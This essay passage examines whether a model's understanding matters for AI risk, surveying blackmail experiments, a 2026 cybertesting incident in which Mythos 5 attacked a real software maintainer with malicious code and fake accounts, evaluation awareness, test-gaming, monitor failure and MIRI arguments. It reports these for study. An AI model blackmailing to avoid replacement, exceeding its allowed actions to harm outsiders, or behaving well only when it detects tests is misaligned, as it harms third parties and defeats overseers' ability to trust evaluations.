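Someone who accepts janus's account of characters could find it reassuring, because if the assistant is a role, its threats are no more dangerous than those of an actor playing Macbeth.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds answered this in *Role play with large language models*, published in Nature in 2023. They recommend the language of role play because it lets people describe a chatbot's apparent beliefs and wishes without crediting it with human ones. They give the example of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot needn't settle on one. If the user asks for the answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies.

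But they warn against taking comfort in the idea that a chatbot is only playing a role. If a chatbot can send emails or move money, it could do as much harm playing a character that fights for its survival as a person who really was fighting for survival. Similarly, a user tricked into paying a fraudster loses the money even if the fraudster was a chatbot playing a role.

The reply works because a model playing a role can make a real bank transfer, while an actor playing Macbeth holds only a prop dagger. But it doesn't answer a narrower version of the objection. An actor who noticed that the dagger was real would stop, and a model might do the same. If models behave badly only when they think a situation is fictional, telling them that it is real should make them safer. Two sets of experiments provide evidence on whether it does.

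### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, tested 16 models from several developers in made-up companies. Each model could read and send the company's email and had a harmless business goal. The researchers then told it that a newer model would replace it, or that the company's direction now conflicted with its goal, and left it no ethical way to succeed. In one scenario, the emails revealed that the executive behind the replacement was having an affair. Models from every developer blackmailed people, leaked secrets or did similar things in at least some cases.

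In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Contrary to what the actor comparison predicts, it blackmailed the executive more often when it said the situation was real (55.1% of those runs) than when it said it was being tested (6.5%).

The researchers didn't assign those beliefs, however. The model's own description of its situation determined how each run was classified, and whatever made it describe the situation as real might also have made blackmail more likely. The figures are also consistent with janus's view, since a character in a story normally treats the story as real. But they do show that Claude's description of its situation helped predict what it would do, so anyone estimating the risk would want to know it. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misconduct in the original blackmail tests.

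### The replay of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that involved retrieving protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and made fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

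Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were part of the exercise, so perhaps it attacked because it thought it was playing a game. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the incident offline, with another program generating the responses from the internet. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers removed the misleading words from that summary and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and about what the exercise allowed.

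After about four clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as out of bounds and harmful to a real person. But with all 16 in place, it still attacked or prepared to attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three runs in 25.

Unlike the blackmail figures, this comparison tests cause and effect, because the researchers chose what the model read. It is strong evidence against the hope that a model will stop once it learns that the harm is real. It also supports the irrelevance claim if understanding means being able to say correctly who would get hurt. Mythos 5 could do that, and an examiner who relied on its answers would have wrongly expected it to hold back. One could object that the maintainer in the replay was simulated and that Mythos 5 may have suspected this, but its arguments for thinking so were often poor. It took a settings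 file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, though many human programmers have one. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence that the world was made up.

janus's vocabulary fits the gap between words and conduct quite well. The questions call up a careful adviser and the exercise calls up a determined hacker, just as one model can write both Horvat and Marta. Unfortunately it would have fitted just as well if the two had agreed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a more specific cause, that training favoured reasoning whose conclusions let the model finish its task, whatever the evidence. They call their evidence for this indirect, since they don't know how Anthropic trained the model. If they are right, the cause is the kind of reward that janus's pure predictor never received.

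Other models showed the same gap to differing degrees, but Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. That may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested.

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. GPT-6 Astra's score is the hardest to interpret because it usually wrote in its reasoning, correctly, that the results it saw were fabricated. The researchers still count such behaviour as evidence of danger, because models sometimes say they are in a simulation when they are doing real work, which OpenAI found in 0.76% of its internal traffic. When Mythos 5 held back, the main reason it gave was practical obstacles to the attack.

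## Which facts about a model's insides still matter

Bowman's *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) surveys what researchers at the leading labs broadly believed. At the end, Bowman considers his questions largely separate from whether the models understand language and whether words like "know" and "try" apply to them. He argues that people can judge whether a system is effective, reliable, interpretable or improving quickly without deciding whether it is humanlike underneath.

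Judging whether a system is interpretable, however, requires looking inside it. Four of Bowman's eight points concern what happens inside a model, or how poorly people can infer it from outside. He can consistently discuss this because he sets aside only whether a human word such as "understand" fits a model's workings, not what those workings do.

### Bowman's four claims, then and now

Bowman wrote that language models often appear to form representations of the outside world. In some models, the internal representations of colour words matched facts about how people perceive colour. Others tracked where the objects in a story were as the story went on. He thought that models in 2023 did such things "only weakly and sporadically", but expected the ability to become more robust as models grew. It seems to have done so, judging by the puzzle descriptions from GPT-6 Astra that impressed even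 Marcus.

He also wrote that developers had no reliable way to steer a model. Careful prompts and further training helped, but neither guaranteed that the model would behave well in every situation, or even try to. More capable models are better at grasping what developers want, but they are also better at recognising the circumstances of their training, and may learn to behave well only in those circumstances. For example, if a model trained to tell the truth can predict which claims the human raters will check, it may learn to be truthful only about those claims.

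Both trends have continued. Claude repaired Piper's video game without detailed instructions, while Mythos 5 kept attacking in the Security Institute's replay even when told that its target was real.

Bowman's third claim was that experts could not yet interpret the models. In early 2023, no technique could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model used to produce a given output, and a model's own explanations could be systematically misleading. Researchers can now trace some mechanisms in detail, and Anthropic uses interpretability tools when it audits new models, but nobody can yet determine a model's goals by examining its insides.

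Finally, Bowman warned that brief interactions can make a model look less or more capable than it is. A model that fails a task may succeed when the user adds "think step by step", and people discovered this about GPT-3 only months after its release. A single success may also mean only that the model memorised the answer. Testers can deal with much of this by varying the wording and running many trials, but more trials don't help if the model recognises all of them as tests.

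### How Claude compares two lengths

The study of how Claude predicts line breaks is a good example of progress on the third claim. A simplified version shows why rotating one curve against another lets Claude compare its position in the line with the line's length.

If the numbers from 1 to 100 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is 3.6 degrees. A line length of 80 characters sits at 288 degrees, and the 74th character sits at 266.4. Rotating the character's position forward by six steps, or 21.6 degrees, tests whether exactly six characters remain. The 74th character lands on 288, so the cosine of the angle between its rotated position and the line length is 1, the highest possible value. The 73rd character lands 3.6 degrees short, and the cosine is 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1.

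Adding a second circle that turns five times as fast fixes this. Each character moves the count 18 degrees around the fast circle, so an error of one character lowers the cosine to 0.951. The fast circle repeats every 20 characters, but the slow one shows which repeat the count is in. Each circle takes up two dimensions, so three circles with different speeds would take up six, about as many as Claude uses, though Claude's actual curve is less regular. If the next word is longer than the space left, a line break is likely.

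Anthropic's researchers could work this out without deciding whether Claude understands what a line is. The strange geometry isn't evidence against understanding. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten that one research team uses similarly odd shapes to describe brain cells that track location, and nobody notices those shapes in their own thinking. He adds that nobody could have found Claude's curves by asking Claude about them.

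Counting characters is harmless, so a developer would much rather have an equally detailed account of how a model decides whether it is being tested.

### Two models that pass every test

Two models could behave perfectly in every test even if one shares its developers' aims and the other has different aims, recognises tests and behaves well only until they are over. If, for example, the developers think before testing that there is a 10% chance they have built the second kind, the chance is still 10% after the model passes, because both kinds pass every test.

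Now suppose that researchers find an internal signal that fires in 80% of models of the second kind and in 5% of the first. If it fires, the chance that the model is only waiting becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%

If it stays silent, the chance falls to about 2%. Two models with identical test results can therefore warrant very different risk estimates. A defender of the irrelevance claim could correctly reply that the models still differ in C, which includes what they will do after release, but nobody can observe that behavior in time to use it.

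The result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the signal also fired in 30% of well-meaning models, an alarm would raise the chance only to 23%. Researchers can measure such rates only on models whose aims they already know, such as ones they deliberately trained to misbehave. A model that went wrong by accident might look different inside.

Something close to the first half of this example happened in early 2026, when Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not believe it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

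Anthropic acknowledges that leaving out the runs in which a model mentions a test isn't enough, because the model may recognise a test without saying so. The company therefore also looks for signs of recognition inside the model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5.

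The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how recognising a test changed what Mythos 5.2 did. This is a serious gap, because the 43% would include both a model that notices a test and double-checks its arithmetic and one that notices a test and decides not to steal a password. A well-meaning model may also recognise tests, and what matters is whether it would behave differently outside them. Researchers could check by suppressing the model's internal representation of being in a test and rerunning the test, much as Li's group altered the Othello board represented inside their network.

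### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through their behaviour and that the company has not discovered. Anthropic bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. It considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist, so its argument depends heavily on a claim about what the models are like inside. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

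METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

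The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions.

For now, METR's verdict that the risk is low fits the irrelevance claim fairly well, because it rests mostly on the models' limited capability. But that reason holds only while the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe. Once they are strong enough, Anthropic will need better evidence about their goals, or safeguards that would work whatever those goals are.

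Lawmakers have to interpret the same kind of evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter the company sent to Congress and later walked back. In the letter, Anthropic attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to a misconfiguration, and said they were not best seen as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled this better. Either explanation fits the hacking. Correcting the settings should be enough if a misconfiguration was the whole cause, but if Claude's goals were part of it, Claude might do something similar in a correctly configured system.

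### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, have long argued that an AI could understand human wishes perfectly and still not act on them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, made this argument in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". He imagined programmers writing an AI's goals while the AI is still simple and they don't fully understand human values. The AI later becomes intelligent enough to see what they meant, but it still acts on what they wrote. They can't rely on telling it to adopt better values once it can understand them, because they would have to code that instruction correctly in advance too.

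MIRI's research agenda similarly notes that humans have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and this hasn't turned them against contraception.

This argument partly supports the irrelevance claim, since it implies that a better grasp of human wishes won't by itself make a system safe. But it also makes the danger depend on what the system is trying to achieve, which is another fact about its insides.

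When GPT-4 turned out to be good at moral questions, some people concluded that MIRI had been wrong. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful case, which many readers misunderstood. Matthew Barnett did not say that MIRI had expected AIs to be bad at understanding people. He distinguished two tasks:

1. Write down a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person's judgement would.
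2. Get an AI to care about making that rating high.

Barnett argued that MIRI had expected both tasks to be hard. In a 2017 talk, for instance, Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" and explained that Mickey's instructions had left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what its users meant. Its answers could also distinguish good outcomes from bad ones in plain words that anyone could check. Barnett concluded that the first task was easier than MIRI had thought, but said he was not claiming that GPT-4 cared.

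The MIRI writers replied that the hard part had always been getting an AI to care about human values. Soares said that people had expected an AI to work out what those values were by reading Wikipedia and watching some humans. The two sides also disagreed in part about what "human values" meant. Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people give when asked, while some of his opponents meant what people would want if they knew much more and had reflected much longer. GPT-4 is far better evidence about people's ordinary judgements than about what they would want after that reflection.

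Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well so early. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they became as capable as people, too late for developers to use that understanding to make the machines safe. If it comes earlier, developers have time to use it. So a sound estimate of the risk can depend on when a model comes to understand what people want, even if the model doesn't care.

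Mythos 5 did the first task without the second, because it could say that an attack would harm a real person and then carry it out. A separate copy of the model, asked to judge each command before it ran, might well have stopped the attack. But a judge with ordinary human accuracy is much less useful against a powerful system that searches for plans the judge will wrongly approve. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. It will almost certainly stop them all if the system proposes ten harmful plans, but if the system searches through a million, about 100 will get past.

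In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, or might be lying about its motives. He finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises the way other things a network learns do, but says this doesn't settle what will happen with AIs smarter than people. In the example of the two models, he would presumably start with a probability well below 10% for the one that is waiting, and the MIRI writers would start much higher for a superhuman system. More good behaviour in tests the model can recognise wouldn't bring their estimates closer, but evidence from inside the model about its aims might.

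The distinction also has practical uses. When a model helps someone do harm, Anthropic wants to know whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and went ahead. Better examples of what counts as harmful might fix the first problem but would do little about the second, because the model had already recognised the harm.

### Trust in a machine that seems to understand

Emily Bender, the linguist behind the octopus and parrot comparisons, worries about what people believe. In her view, many harms come from combining fluent text with the human tendency to find meaning in it. For example, people reading a machine translation take smoother prose to be more accurate. In *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) also said that a language model used for search is "arguably more dangerous" when it is right 95% of the time than when it is right 70%.

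A more accurate model can leave users with more uncaught errors if they check its answers less often. Suppose someone asks 1,000 questions. The 70% model gets 300 wrong, so the user learns to check nine answers in ten, and about 30 errors slip through. The 95% model gets 50 wrong, but if the user comes to trust it and checks only one answer in ten, about 45 slip through. These checking rates are invented, and with more careful users the 95% model would let far fewer errors through than the 70% model.

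The harm from misplaced trust in a model comes from what users believe and how they act on it, so it can be calculated without settling whether the model understands. The calculation needs only the model's error rate and the user's checking rate, and researchers can measure both. The same 45 errors would slip through even if philosophers proved that the model understood every word. Understanding may still seem to matter when people trust a model because they wrongly think it understands, but a true belief that it understands could make them just as careless.

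I think that's right, but measuring is harder than the reply implies. Bender asks for thorough testing on the intended use, with a version that doesn't change behind the scenes. Companies replace their models every few months, and people's habits change with them, so someone would have to keep measuring both.

Error rates also give little information about situations that nobody has tested, such as the one in which the Tesla ran into the jet. Evidence that a medical model represents the causes of a disease, rather than a few giveaway words in the notes, would be a reason to trust it more in such situations. Testing it on unusual cases would be better still, when a hospital can find them.

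Underestimating language models can also do harm. A manager who has heard that they are only parrots may see no need to restrict what a model can do on the company's network.

Bender also objects that synthetic text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it. Even a very accurate system makes some errors, and somebody has to answer for them, so measuring reliability doesn't fix this. She would hold a person or organisation responsible for the text, which a court could do without deciding whether the model understood what it wrote.
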